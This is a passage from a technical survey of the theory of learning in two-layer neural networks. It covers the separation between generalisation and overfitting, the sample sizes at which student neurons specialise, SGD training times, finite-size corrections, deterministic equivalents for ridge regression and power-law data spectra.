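Other networks do have a long interval between learning and overfitting. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied gradient flow on the network

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

in which both layers train and each wᵢ keeps length one. The labels are noisy and depend on a single direction u of the input, through a function with a linear part. The ratio n/(Nd) stays fixed, and the limit takes n and d to infinity before N.

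If the second-layer weights aᵢ start at a size that doesn't grow with N, training has two well-separated stages. The first takes a time of order one, during which the neurons turn towards u and the training and test errors fall together. If the activation suits the target, the test error falls to the level of the label noise, the lowest possible. Little then changes until a time of order N, when the aᵢ have grown to order √N, the training error goes to zero and the test error rises. The neurons' overlap with u drops to about 1/√N, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The test error ends up at the level of a kernel method whose kernel doesn't depend on the data.

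The delay comes from the size of the aᵢ. Bartlett proved in 1996 that a network of this form can't fit noisy labels unless the average |aᵢ| is of order √N, and gradient flow increases the aᵢ slowly. At a fixed n/(Nd), a wider network therefore overfits later. If the aᵢ start at order √N, the network skips most of the useful stage. It quickly finds the best linear approximation to the target, then fits the noise by moving its first-layer weights in directions perpendicular to u.

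This analysis is also not fully rigorous. Montanari and Urbani replace the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian functions of the weights, and analyse the resulting equations by numerical integration and expansions for large N. SGD runs on actual networks with d = 200 follow the predicted curves. Two short theorems confirm part of the analysis. One bounds the gap between test and training error by a constant times (1 + time)²/√N, which rules out overfitting before a time of order N^(1/4) but leaves open whether overfitting is delayed until a time of order N. The other shows that the equations for the learning stage hold for a time that grows very slowly with N.

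Martin and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results mainly to the activation. A centred quadratic has no linear part, so there is no early signal to turn all neurons towards u. They also mention the width of the target and the order of the limits.

A scaling argument suggests that the target's width matters a great deal. When the target depends on one direction, all N student neurons can align with it and their outputs add up, so aᵢ of order one are enough to learn it. When N* is proportional to d, the target has many directions, and neurons that point in different directions have nearly uncorrelated outputs. The sum of N such outputs, each of size aᵢ/N, is only of order aᵢ/√N. The aᵢ must therefore be of order √N to produce outputs of order one, and at that size the network can also start to fit noise. The students in the simulations of Martin and colleagues already start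 at this scale. In the proportional limit, weights large enough to represent the target are thus also large enough to overfit, so their slow growth no longer separates learning from overfitting.

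## Other activation functions: when neurons match individual target neurons

A network with quadratic activation can match its target exactly without containing any of the target's neurons. For example, two neurons that apply z² to x₁ and x₂ together compute the target x₁² + x₂². Two neurons that apply it to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 compute the same function, so it is impossible to determine from any amount of data which pair produced the labels. With the activation z³, the first pair computes x₁³ + x₂³ and the second computes (x₁³ + 3x₁x₂²)/√2, so a few examples are enough to distinguish them.

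Rotating the neurons of a quadratic network leaves its output unchanged. At width N = ρd, a rotation has about N²/2 parameters, which is of order d², like the number of samples. Gaussian weights don't remove this freedom, because a rotation also leaves their distribution unchanged. Activation components of degree three and higher do remove it, leaving only the order of the neurons undetermined. There are N! orderings, and log N! is about N log N, which is negligible next to d². Restricting the weights to +1 and −1 has a similar effect even with a quadratic activation, since a rotation generally turns them into other numbers.

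In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and three co-authors computed the lowest possible error for general activations and n = αd² samples. They found that the best predictor specialises at a critical sample size, meaning that individual student neurons begin to align with individual target neurons.

### Two kinds of overlap

The labels are

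y = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) + noise of variance Δ,

where the vectors wᵢ have length about one and the aᵢ have mean square one. The student has the same architecture and knows how the target was drawn. It may also know the aᵢ. There are only N of them against Nd first-layer weights, so having to learn them doesn't change the limiting error.

Now draw a student at random from the Bayesian posterior, call its weight vectors wᵢ′, and number its neurons to match the target's as well as possible. Two quantities describe what it has learned:

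R₂ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ′)²

Q(a) = the average of wᵢ·wᵢ′ over the neurons whose second-layer weight is a.

R₂ compares the quadratic parts of the two networks, and it can reach its maximum even when no student neuron resembles any target neuron. Q(a) is zero unless individual student neurons align with target neurons. Barbier and colleagues define the specialisation threshold for neurons of weight a as the largest α at which Q(a) is still zero.

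If ā is the mean of the second-layer weights, the lowest possible error, not counting the label noise, is

(μ₂²/2)(1 + ρā² − R₂) + Σₖ (μₖ²/k!)(1 − E[a²Q(a)ᵏ]), with k running from 3.

The linear part of the target is absent because d² samples determine it almost exactly. The quadratic part depends on R₂, and all the higher-degree parts depend only on Q.

Degree two differs from higher degrees because of the size of random overlaps. With equal second-layer weights, the general overlap is Rₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ′)ᵏ. If the student's neurons are unrelated to the target's, each of the N² products is about 1/√d in size. Their squares then add up to R₂ = N/d = ρ, which stays of order one. Their fourth powers average 3/d², so R₄ is 3N/d², which vanishes. At d = 100 and N = 50, R₂ is 0.5 and R₄ is 0.015. Many weak overlaps can therefore add up to a useful match at degree two, but a match at higher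 degrees requires strong overlaps between individual neurons.

### Below and above the threshold

Below the threshold, Q is zero and the student learns at most the linear and quadratic parts of the target. The rest acts as extra label noise, with a variance of only 0.0113 for the ReLU. The error in this phase depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights only through its mean and variance, so Barbier and colleagues call the phase universal. In their simulations, targets with Gaussian weights and targets with ±1 weights followed the same theory. An extension of GAMP-RIE, the algorithm for quadratic networks, reaches this error in polynomial time.

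Universality must fail once the sample is large enough to distinguish targets with ±1 weights from targets with real-valued weights. A ±1 weight carries at most one bit of information, whereas a real number carries an unlimited amount.

Above the threshold, the student aligns with the target's neurons and learns the components of every degree together. For a ReLU target with ρ = 0.5, equal second-layer weights, α = 5 and almost no label noise (Δ = 0.0001), the specialised solution has an error of 0.000011, compared with 0.0122 for the universal solution. Of that 0.0122, 0.0113 comes from the part of the target that the universal solution can't learn. The rest comes from estimating the quadratic part, which has 0.375d² free parameters, from 5d² labels with effective noise of about 0.0113.

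At this noise level, specialisation begins at α = 0.22 if all second-layer weights are equal, at 0.12 if they are ±1, and at 0.02 if they are Gaussian. With d = 100, α = 0.22 corresponds to 2,200 samples for a target with 5,000 weights. The quadratic part of the same target would on its own need 3,750 noiseless samples for perfect recovery, so the neurons start to align before the student has determined the combination of their weights.

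If the activation has a quadratic part (μ₂ ≠ 0), as the ReLU does, the error falls gradually in the universal phase. Odd activations such as tanh have no quadratic part, so the error stays flat until the threshold and then drops suddenly.

Past the threshold, random features can't match the network's error, even with far more parameters. *Statistical physics of deep learning* compares the two for d = 150 and a 75-neuron target. The optimal 75-neuron network had a lower error than a random features model with 33,750 neurons and a tuned ridge penalty.

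These formulas come from the replica method and have not been proved. The main hypothesis, also used by Cui and colleagues for n of order d, is that the outputs of several posterior networks on a new input are jointly Gaussian. A test at d = 300 supports this. The moment generating function of the outputs, which determines their joint distribution, deviated from the Gaussian prediction by 1.5% on average over a grid of test points. In the first paper, Barbier and colleagues didn't expect their formula to be exact. For a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, it could wrongly predict specialisation, although the free entropy, the quantity being maximised, was off by less than 1%. The later paper conjectures that the formulas are exact in some cases.

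### The strongest neurons come first

A target neuron with a larger second-layer weight has a larger effect on the labels, so fewer samples are needed to identify it. Barbier and colleagues tested this with a tanh-type target whose second-layer weights took the values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 in equal proportions. As α grew, the neurons with the larger weights aligned first, and the others followed in a separate transition. Continuously distributed weights produce an infinite sequence of transitions.

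Nguyen and Barbier give the condition for a single neuron when μ₂ = 0, which covers all odd activations. Write vᵢ for neuron i's second-layer weight including the factor 1/√N, so that the vᵢ² add up to one, and let ε be the lowest possible error. The student learns neuron i only if its signal-to-noise ratio

(n/d)·vᵢ²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a number λ_σ that depends on the activation. The errors that the student still makes on other neurons count as noise here, so learning one neuron lowers the bar for the rest.

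The overlap always jumps at the threshold. For an activation with only a cubic part, scaled to unit variance, the overlap q that the student reaches at signal-to-noise ratio λ maximises

λq³ + q + ln(1 − q).

The first term is the gain from fitting the labels better, and the other two are the penalty for narrowing down the neuron's direction. For small q the penalty is about q²/2, which outweighs λq³ at any λ, so a slight alignment never gives a net gain. Solving the equations gives λ_σ ≈ 1.46, where q jumps from 0 to about 0.65. If the activation were quadratic, the gain would be λq², of the same order as the penalty, and q would grow continuously from zero once λ passed 1/2. This matches the threshold of half a sample per weight that Maillard and colleagues found for narrow quadratic targets.

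When the target's weights vᵢ follow a power law, proportional to i^(−β) with β > 1/2, the sequence of transitions turns into a smooth learning curve. The condition for learning a neuron holds for about the first K = (n/d)^(1/(2β)) neurons. Each of these has d weights to estimate, which contributes an error of order d/n, so together they contribute an error of order Kd/n. The neurons not yet learned contribute a total error of the same order, so the lowest possible error is proportional to Kd/n. For β = 1, it falls like 1/√n while the student is still learning neurons, and like 1/n once it has learned them all.

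K also predicts the best width for a student trained on limited data. Nguyen and Barbier used Adam to train students on a tanh target with 100 neurons, d = 200 and β = 1. With 40,000 samples, a narrower student had a lower test error than one with 100 neurons, which fitted noise in directions that the data couldn't determine. Students of width close to K followed the predicted power laws, with a small gap to the optimum. Nguyen and Barbier can't tell whether the gap comes from computational difficulty or from their training procedure.

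Their argument removes one neuron at a time and compares the networks with and without it. They assume that each student neuron overlaps only weakly with target neurons other than its own, but they proved this only for equal second-layer weights. Monte Carlo simulations at dimensions of a few hundred agree with the predictions.

Both groups of results extend to deeper targets. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, specialisation starts in the first hidden layer and spreads to later ones, which need more data. The formulas for two hidden layers require μ₂ = 0, and those for three or more also require μ₁ = 0, because otherwise there are too many overlaps to track. For two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, both proportional to d, Nguyen and Barbier find that nothing is learnable until n is of order N₁d. The whole first layer then aligns in a single jump, together with the strongest neurons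 of the second. Beyond that point the error is proportional to N₁d/n, whatever the output weights.

### Algorithms that miss the specialised solution

The thresholds above describe what the data determine, which an algorithm may not be able to find. Barbier and colleagues compared the two using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples networks from the posterior by simulating a particle moving through the space of weights. They started some runs at the target's weights and others at random weights. Starting at the target's weights is impossible in practice, but it shows whether the specialised solution exists and is stable.

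With d = 150, ρ = 0.5 and a ReLU target with equal second-layer weights, Monte Carlo runs that started at the target stayed at the specialised error, while runs from random weights got stuck at the universal error. Adam, also from random weights, had about twice the universal error, as a single random draw from the posterior would in that phase. For tanh with equal second-layer weights, Monte Carlo runs from both kinds of start reached the specialised error, but Adam did not. Experiments on targets with ±1 first-layer weights used a simpler sampler that proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them. From a random start, it never found the specialised solution when the second-layer weights were also discrete, and its error could be higher than GAMP-RIE's.

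To measure how the difficulty grows with d, Barbier and colleagues timed runs in a setting where Adam eventually succeeds. The target was the ReLU network described above with α = 5 and Δ = 0.0001, far beyond the specialisation threshold. They tuned the batch size separately for each dimension and counted the updates until the test error fell clearly below the universal value of 0.0122. They also timed Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on an activation with only quadratic and cubic parts, at α = 1 and Δ = 0.1. They then fitted both an exponential in d and a power of d to the times. The table gives the misfit (χ²) of each curve for one of the three stopping criteria in each experiment, with smaller values indicating a better fit.

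| Second-layer weights | Adam: exponential | Adam: power law | Monte Carlo: exponential | Monte Carlo: power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6 | 32.3 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| ±1 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

For equal and ±1 weights, the exponential fits better at every stopping criterion. For Gaussian weights, the experiments are inconclusive. These results suggest that discrete second-layer weights make a target hard to learn, which is plausible because no neuron stands out enough to be learned first. Adam's test error on the discrete targets plateaued for longer as d increased.

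The evidence is only suggestive, because each point averages ten targets and a steep power law looks much like an exponential over a limited range of dimensions. Still, *Statistical physics of deep learning* estimates the training time for many targets at about exp(cd), with a constant c below 1 that depends on the activation.

A similar hard phase appears in narrower networks, so the hardness doesn't depend on N being proportional to d. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) studies targets whose width is large but much smaller than d. In these networks too, neurons specialise once n is proportional to the number of weights, and for a range of sample sizes Langevin dynamics takes exponentially long to find the specialised solution. The two theories agree at every sample size if μ₂ = 0. For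 other activations they differ, because a narrow network has no counterpart of the universal phase, in which many weak overlaps combine to fit the quadratic part.

### SGD on fresh samples: the collective phase

Zhou and colleagues studied this question by analyzing training. Their student and target networks have the same width, all second-layer weights equal one, and the labels have no noise. The student learns by one-pass SGD. Each step uses one new example, so the number of steps again equals the number of samples, and then rescales the first-layer matrix to keep its total length fixed.

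At the start, the overlaps between student and target neurons are approximately independent Gaussians of size 1/√d. Zhou and colleagues observed that they stay approximately Gaussian for a long time and made this an assumption, which they call Gaussian closure. Under this assumption, two collective variables, the overlaps R₁ and R₂ of the linear and quadratic parts, describe the whole early phase. Each has a target–student and a student–student version, so the analysis tracks four numbers instead of N² overlaps.

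The network learns the linear part first. With learning rate η, each step reduces the distance between the target–student R₁ and its final value by a fraction 2ημ₁²/d. For a ReLU network with d = 100 and η = 0.1, this distance shrinks by a factor of e every 2,000 steps.

The quadratic part is slower by a factor of order d. Write T₂ and S₂ for the target's and the student's overlaps with themselves, computed like R₂. Each step raises R₂ by

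(4ημ₂²/d²)·[T₂ − S₂ + R₂(S₂ − R₂)/ρ].

For a random start, T₂ = S₂ = 1 + ρ and R₂ = ρ, so the bracket equals 1. The push comes entirely from the last term, which exists because training keeps the total length of the weights fixed. R₂ has to rise by 1, which would take the ReLU network in the example about 157,000 steps at the initial speed. When all three overlaps are equal, the bracket is zero and the student has learned the quadratic part.

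The loss then stops falling. The student's components of degree three and above are still uncorrelated with the target's, so both networks' components add to the squared difference. For the ReLU, the loss plateaus at 2 × 0.0113 ≈ 0.023. The optimal predictor avoids the student's contribution by averaging over many networks, which explains why Adam's plateaus in the hardness experiments were near twice the universal error.

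In simulations with N = 400 and d = 100, the equations closely matched the loss up to the plateau. With an activation that has only linear and quadratic parts, there is no plateau, and the equations matched the loss all the way to zero. With tanh, μ₂ = 0, so the quadratic stage is missing.

### The time to specialisation

On the plateau, the linear and quadratic parts no longer contribute to the average gradient. The next nonzero degree drives the learning. Zhou and colleagues call it the specialisation exponent:

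r = the smallest k ≥ 3 with μₖ ≠ 0.

For the ReLU, μ₃ = 0 and μ₄ = −1/√(2π), so r = 4. For tanh and most other odd activations, μ₃ is nonzero, so r = 3. The same is true of ELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU.

Consider one student neuron and the target neuron it most resembles, and let ω be their overlap. Under gradient flow,

dω/dt = (2rη/(Nd))·(μᵣ²/r!)·ω^(r−1).

The growth rate depends on a power of ω itself, so a small overlap grows very slowly at first and then explodes. Almost all the time goes into the beginning, and the starting value of ω determines how long it takes. That value is larger than for a typical pair, because the student neuron has N target neurons to choose from. The largest of N Gaussian overlaps is of order √(log N/N). Integrating from there gives a time of order

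(1/η)·N^(1 + r/2)/(log N)^((r−2)/2).

The learning rate can't be arbitrarily large. Each random gradient lengthens the weights, and the rescaling that follows shrinks every overlap slightly, by an amount proportional to η²ω. The growth term must win against this shrinkage at the start, when it is weakest, which limits η to about (log N/N)^((r−2)/2). With a learning rate of this size, specialisation takes

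N^r/(log N)^(r−2)

samples, up to a constant. For one neuron learning a one-neuron target whose lowest component has degree r, one-pass SGD needs only about d^(r−1). The additional factor of N arises because each label is a sum over N target neurons, so any single one of them accounts for only a fraction 1/N of the signal.

| Activation | r | Samples at fixed η | Samples with η reduced as required |
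|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, ELU | 3 | N^(5/2)/√(log N) | N³/log N |
| ReLU | 4 | N³/log N | N⁴/(log N)² |

In simulations with r from 3 to 6 and η = 0.1 throughout, networks of up to N = d = 560 followed the faster scaling for fixed η. Zhou and colleagues did not need to lower the learning rate as N grew, contrary to what one would expect from the shrinkage argument.

### Why learning the quadratic part first helps

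They explain this with a mechanism they call quadratic shielding. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the target, the sum of its weight vectors equals the target's, and so does its matrix Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ. Its weights can then differ from the target's only by rotations that mix neurons without changing this matrix.

Each example still pushes the weights off these conditions, because its gradient contains random contributions from the linear and quadratic parts of the activation. But the average gradient pulls them back within about d/η steps for the linear condition and d²/η for the quadratic one. Both times are much shorter than the time to specialisation, so the disturbances don't accumulate. Only the random motion along the rotations accumulates, and it is much weaker. The variance of the accumulated noise scales as ε⁴ instead of ε², where ε² = μᵣ²/r! is the strength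 of the degree-r component.

The largest safe learning rate rises by the same factor as the noise falls, about 75 for the ReLU, and specialisation happens about 75 times sooner. The power of N in the formula doesn't change. The factor is large because the ReLU's degree-four component is so small that noise from the lower-degree components is the main obstacle.

Learning the quadratic part also raises the typical size of the starting overlaps from √(1/d) to √(1/d + 1/N), by the formula for the overlaps on the plateau, because the student's weight vectors now concentrate on the same directions as the target's. At N = d, this increases the starting overlap by a factor of √2 and halves the ReLU's specialisation time.

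The shielding argument assumes that the weights stay on the set defined by the two conditions, but SGD enforces these conditions only on average. To test the argument, Zhou and colleagues tracked how far the overlaps drifted during the plateau. As predicted, the drift was proportional to ε² over short intervals and to ε⁴ over intervals longer than the quadratic part's learning time, though their derivation as a whole remains heuristic.

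### How neurons pair up

The outcome of specialisation depends on which degrees the activation contains. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by the linear function z, so their components of degree two and above are identical. The degree-four signal is therefore the same whether a ReLU student neuron aligns with a target neuron or points in exactly the opposite direction, and the sign of the initial overlap determines which happens. With second-layer weights fixed at one, a student with some neurons aligned and others opposite can't reproduce the linear part of the target exactly, and it stays stuck at a nonzero error. In earlier experiments, Safran and Shamir found ReLU networks stuck in this way and showed that a few extra neurons can free them.

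In tanh networks, the signal has a sign, so student neurons align with target neurons in the correct direction. During the transition, some pairs of student neurons point in opposite directions and cancel, which temporarily removes them from the output. They all eventually align with a target neuron. ELU has both odd and even components and shows neither effect, although several student neurons may at first align with the same target neuron.

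Zhou and colleagues found no small set of equations for the transition itself. Once each student neuron has matched a target neuron, the dynamics become simple again, and the overlaps between matched neurons go to 1, or to ±1 for the ReLU.

### Is the gap between d² and N^r unavoidable?

In principle, a number of samples of order d² is enough to determine the target's neurons, but one-pass SGD needs many more. When d and N both double, d² grows by a factor of 4. The number of samples SGD needs grows almost 8-fold for tanh and almost 16-fold for the ReLU, according to the formula with reduced learning rates. Even at a fixed learning rate, it grows almost 8-fold for the ReLU.

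Nobody has proved that this gap is unavoidable. The SGD figures are for one-pass SGD, which uses each example only once, so they are not a lower limit for all efficient algorithms. For narrow targets, Dandi, Arnaboldi and others have shown that reusing examples lets two-layer networks learn directions that one-pass SGD finds only with far more data. Zhou and colleagues call the effect of reuse when N is proportional to d an important open question.

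In the timing experiments, Adam reused a fixed set of 5d² examples. If a reused example helped training as much as a fresh one, the fixed-η formula for the ReLU would predict that the number of passes through the data grows only like d/log d. For targets with equal or ±1 second-layer weights, however, an exponential fits the measured times better. This suggests that reuse doesn't fully substitute for new data on these targets, though the comparison is rough because Adam is a different algorithm from SGD.

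The two results are compatible if both hold, because specialisation may take exponential time with n of order d² but takes polynomial time with n of order N³/log N or N⁴/(log N)². An efficient algorithm could exist anywhere in between, and Barbier and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time method can beat GAMP-RIE with samples of order d². They tend to think that none can when the target's first-layer weights are ±1, unless the method has substantial prior information about the target. When the target's second-layer weights vary widely, students that Nguyen and Barbier trained with Adam on a fixed data set came close to the optimal error, so the gap is not always large.

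## Applying the limit to a finite network

A real network has a fixed width, input dimension and sample size, and these numbers are consistent with more than one limit. Suppose d = 100, N = 50 and n = 5,000, with almost noiseless labels from a ReLU network of the same shape whose second-layer weights are +1 or −1. Under linear sample scaling, n/d = 50, and the formula of Cui and colleagues gives a best possible error of 0.28, which a linear predictor can reach. Under quadratic scaling, n/d² = 0.5, about four times the value at which Barbier and colleagues find that specialisation begins for such a target, so the best possible error is close to zero.

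### Which scaling to use

Each limit drops terms that are small only if its assumption about n holds. Linear scaling ignores what can be learned from the labels about the target's second-order coefficients. A general quadratic function has 5,050 of these when d = 100, so 200 labels can determine at most 4% of them, but 5,000 labels can determine 99%. Quadratic scaling ignores the error in estimating the linear part. For least squares, that error is d/(n − d) times the variance that the linear fit can't explain, or 100% of that variance at n = 200 and 2% at n = 5,000. Linear scaling therefore suits the smaller sample and quadratic scaling the larger one. At n = 1,000 the two neglected shares are 20% and 11%, so neither limit is a close approximation.

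The two sets of formulas agree where d ≪ n ≪ d². As n/d grows, the error under linear scaling levels off at the variance of the target's nonlinear part. The error under quadratic scaling starts from the same level at small n/d², as Maillard and colleagues point out for their formula. But at d = 100, d² is only 100 times d, which leaves little room for n to be both much larger than d and much smaller than d².

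In standard image data sets, the number of training images can be much larger than the input dimension. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs with 3,072 values each.

| Data set | n/d | n/d² | Widest quadratic target the labels could determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77 | 0.098 | 81 neurons |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.005 | 16 neurons |

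The last column applies the perfect recovery threshold ρ* − ρ*²/2, which assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. Images are far from isotropic, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If the MNIST images varied mainly along 100 directions, n/d² would be 6 instead of 0.098. For real data, the choice of d can therefore matter more than the choice of scaling.

### How fast the finite-size error shrinks

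The RF and NT formulas of Ghorbani and colleagues hold up to a term that vanishes as d grows, but the theorems don't give its size. For the NT model one can calculate it. The frozen weights span a uniformly random subspace, and averaging over all rotations of that subspace gives, for any d and any ρ below 1,

average NT error = (1 − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ)·[T + (1 − T)(d − 2)/((d − 1)(d + 2))].

The limiting formula omits only the last term in the bracket, so its error is about ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − T)/d. At ρ = 0.5 and T = 1/3, the limit is 0.3333, compared with 0.3350 at d = 100 and 0.3457 at d = 10. The perfect recovery threshold has a correction of similar relative size. With d = 100 and 50 target neurons, the exact parameter count is 3,775, while the limiting formula gives 3,750.

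Finite-size corrections are larger near a threshold. In the Gaussian surrogate for random features with N < n and no penalty, the limiting formula multiplies the unexplained variance by N/(n − N), while the exact average factor for Gaussian features is N/(n − N − 1). With n = 300 samples, the limiting factor is 1% too low at N = 200, 10% too low at N = 290, and half the exact value at N = 298. The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix also fluctuates by order d^(−2/3), or about 0.05 at d = 100, so a learned direction that only just clears the detection threshold won't reliably stand out.

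Some predicted regimes are wide only in enormous networks. In the theory of Moniri and colleagues, one gradient step adds quadratic but not cubic features for a range of step sizes. The ratio of the largest to the smallest step size in this range grows only like N^(1/12), so it is below two at N = 500 and reaches ten only at 10¹² neurons.

The effect of a logarithmic factor on a fitted exponent also shrinks slowly as N grows. For a ReLU network trained at a fixed learning rate, the formula of Zhou and colleagues gives a specialisation time proportional to N³/log N. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve at N is 3 − 1/ln N. At N = 560, the largest width in their simulations, the slope is 2.84, so a fitted exponent slightly below 3 would be consistent with the theory.

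Papers that measure a discrepancy at moderate size usually find a small one. Barbier and colleagues, for example, found 1.5% in their test of Gaussian outputs. Martin and colleagues saw slight differences between runs with real measurement matrices and runs with Gaussian ones, which they attributed to the finite dimension. Most other comparisons are plots with no stated deviation.

### Formulas that don't need a limit

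For linear methods there is a better option than choosing a limit. Consider ridge regression on features whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues s₁, s₂, …, where the target has coefficient βᵢ along the i-th eigenvector and the label noise has variance τ². The equations given for random features turn these eigenvalues into a constant c and an effective number of parameters K. The test error is then approximately

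(n·bias + τ²K)/(n − K), with bias = c² Σᵢ sᵢβᵢ²/(sᵢ + c)².

One can insert the actual n and eigenvalues into the approximation without deciding whether n is "of order d" or "of order d²". Mathematicians call such a non-random approximation to a random quantity a deterministic equivalent.

Cheng and Montanari proved bounds on the approximation's error, which *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) summarises. The bounds do not require a fixed ratio between the number of features and n or limit how unequal the eigenvalues can be, and they allow infinitely many features. They are multiplicative, meaning they control the relative error. An approximation with a relative error of 1% remains useful however small the test error becomes, whereas one with an absolute error of 0.01 is useless if the test error is 0.001.

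Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved a bound of this kind for random features. The proof requires the features to satisfy a concentration condition, but in their experiments the formula also worked on real and synthetic data sets that the proof doesn't cover. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) builds on this result, adding that it holds for each individual target, without averaging over random targets. The paper also extends the approach to a second model, the student, trained on the first model's predictions.

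Networks with a trained first layer have no such guarantee yet. Work on power-law targets provides numerical evidence that the formulas for quadratic networks are equally robust.

### When the order of limits matters

The results of a theory of training can depend on whether it takes the limit of long time or of high dimension first. Martin and colleagues found a clear example in the last phase of gradient flow with weight decay. At finite d, the network approaches its end point exponentially fast. If d goes to infinity first, the average squared distance from the end point falls only as a power of the training time t. It falls like t⁻³ if the student has more than ρ_min·d neurons, the width above which extra neurons change nothing, and like t⁻¹ if it has fewer.

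Both power laws follow from counting eigenvalues. Late in training, the student fits a noisy version of the target matrix, minus a constant due to weight decay. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue x, it converges at a rate proportional to |x|. At time t, the directions with |x| well above 1/t have converged, and those with |x| below about 1/t still have errors of size 1/t. In the limit, the eigenvalues fill an interval without gaps, so about 1/t of them lie this close to zero. The total squared error is therefore about (1/t)·(1/t)² = t⁻³.

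A narrow student must also learn which eigenvectors to keep. It separates two candidates at a rate proportional to the difference between their eigenvalues, so at time t it has not sorted the roughly 1/t of eigenvectors nearest the cutoff. The error on each of these is as large as its eigenvalue, so the total error falls only as 1/t.

With finite d, neighbouring eigenvalues are about 1/d apart. Once t is well above d, the student has resolved every gap, and the remaining error decays exponentially at a rate of order 1/d. If the constants are of order one, the switch from power-law to exponential decay at d = 100 comes when the squared error is about 10⁻⁶ for a wide student and about 1% for a narrow one. Someone training a narrow student would thus see the power law over most of the useful run. In a simulation of the simplified dynamics with a purely random target matrix, the errors followed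 both power laws, including the predicted constants, until very late times.

The same small gaps explain the log d in the stability calculation for narrow students. A pair of eigenvectors on either side of the cutoff responds to a disturbance in inverse proportion to the gap between their eigenvalues. The sum of the squared responses over all pairs grows like log d because the smallest gaps are of order 1/d. Going from d = 100 to d = 10,000 only doubles log d, so simulations at feasible sizes can hardly show whether the effect eventually matters.

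Other pairs of limits do commute. If n/d² goes to infinity after the proportional limit, the noise and memory terms in the equations of Martin and colleagues vanish, leaving the equations for unlimited data. For a student at least as wide as the target, the final error with a weight-decay penalty λ is then the average of min(x, λ)² over the target's eigenvalues x. Letting n go to infinity before d gives the same value, which is reassuring for the 2019 results of Ghorbani and colleagues, since they take the limits in that order.

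For the lowest possible error, the order of limits also doesn't matter when the target has few neurons, since Maillard and colleagues obtained the same curve in either order. This may not hold for gradient flow. A target with a fixed number of neurons can be learned from a number of samples proportional to d, so n/d² goes to zero. The target would then be indistinguishable from zero in the equations of Martin and colleagues, who conjecture that their setting can't describe this case.

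### Real data

The formulas for fully trained networks of width ρd assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, and the simulations that support them use inputs from the same distribution. Tests on real images use models with fixed features.

The main paper here, *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021), starts from two sets of features of the same input, one that generates the labels and one that the model uses. It treats the two as a single Gaussian vector with an arbitrary covariance and computes the resulting learning curves. These matched the curves of real feature maps on realistic data sets, for methods that include kernel regression and classification, random projections, neural tangent features and hand-designed image filters. The approach also worked for transfer learning on images produced by a generative network. The paper also shows cases where the Gaussian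 curves differ from the true ones.

This mixed result fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a Gaussian model can give the right squared error but the wrong misclassification rate. A match on real images is evidence that the relevant outputs are roughly Gaussian, but it doesn't show that the images themselves are.

The covariance matters a great deal. In many data sets its eigenvalues follow a power law, and the deterministic equivalent shows what this does to n/d. Suppose there are infinitely many features, with eigenvalues sᵢ = i^(−a) for some a > 1, and no ridge penalty. For large n, replacing the sums by integrals gives

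K = (1 − 1/a)·n.

The effective number of parameters, K, is a fixed share of the sample size n, so the variance, (bias + τ²)·K/(n − K), equals (a − 1)(bias + τ²). For a = 2, a model that fits every noisy label exactly has variance equal to the noise variance plus the bias. Adding data never produces an interpolation peak, whereas with isotropic inputs in d dimensions, the error of unregularized linear regression diverges at n = d. No single value of d makes the isotropic formula match the power-law case.

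Correlated inputs also change the speed of training. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) studies a student and a target with the same small number of neurons, on Gaussian inputs whose covariance has a power-law spectrum. The student would converge to the target exponentially fast on isotropic inputs, but with this spectrum the final convergence follows a power law.

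### Targets with power-law spectra

The theory of quadratic networks also assumes that the eigenvalues of the target matrix stay bounded as d grows and settle into a fixed distribution. A target whose directions have very unequal strengths breaks this assumption. Suppose the j-th direction has strength proportional to j^(−γ), with γ > 1/2. The first few directions then carry most of the variance, and almost all eigenvalues are tiny by comparison. In the limit, the distribution of eigenvalues collapses to a point at zero, so it contains no information about those first few directions.

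Such targets are of interest because of neural scaling laws, the observation that the loss of large trained models falls as a power of the amount of data, the model size and the computation. A network that has learned exactly the K strongest directions misses a variance proportional to

Σ_{j>K} j^(−2γ) ≈ K^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1).

For γ = 1, ten directions leave 6% of the variance and a hundred leave 0.6%. The scaling law then depends on how K grows with the resource that limits it. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the results for quadratic activation are:

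| What limits learning | Directions learned, K | Error for γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student width N | N | 1/N |
| n noiseless samples, each used once by SGD | (n/d)^(1/γ) | d/n |
| n noisy samples, best weight decay | (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) | √(d/n) |

The first two rows come from Ben Arous and colleagues. Learning direction j takes training time proportional to j^γ, so n samples are enough to learn roughly (n/d)^(1/γ) directions.

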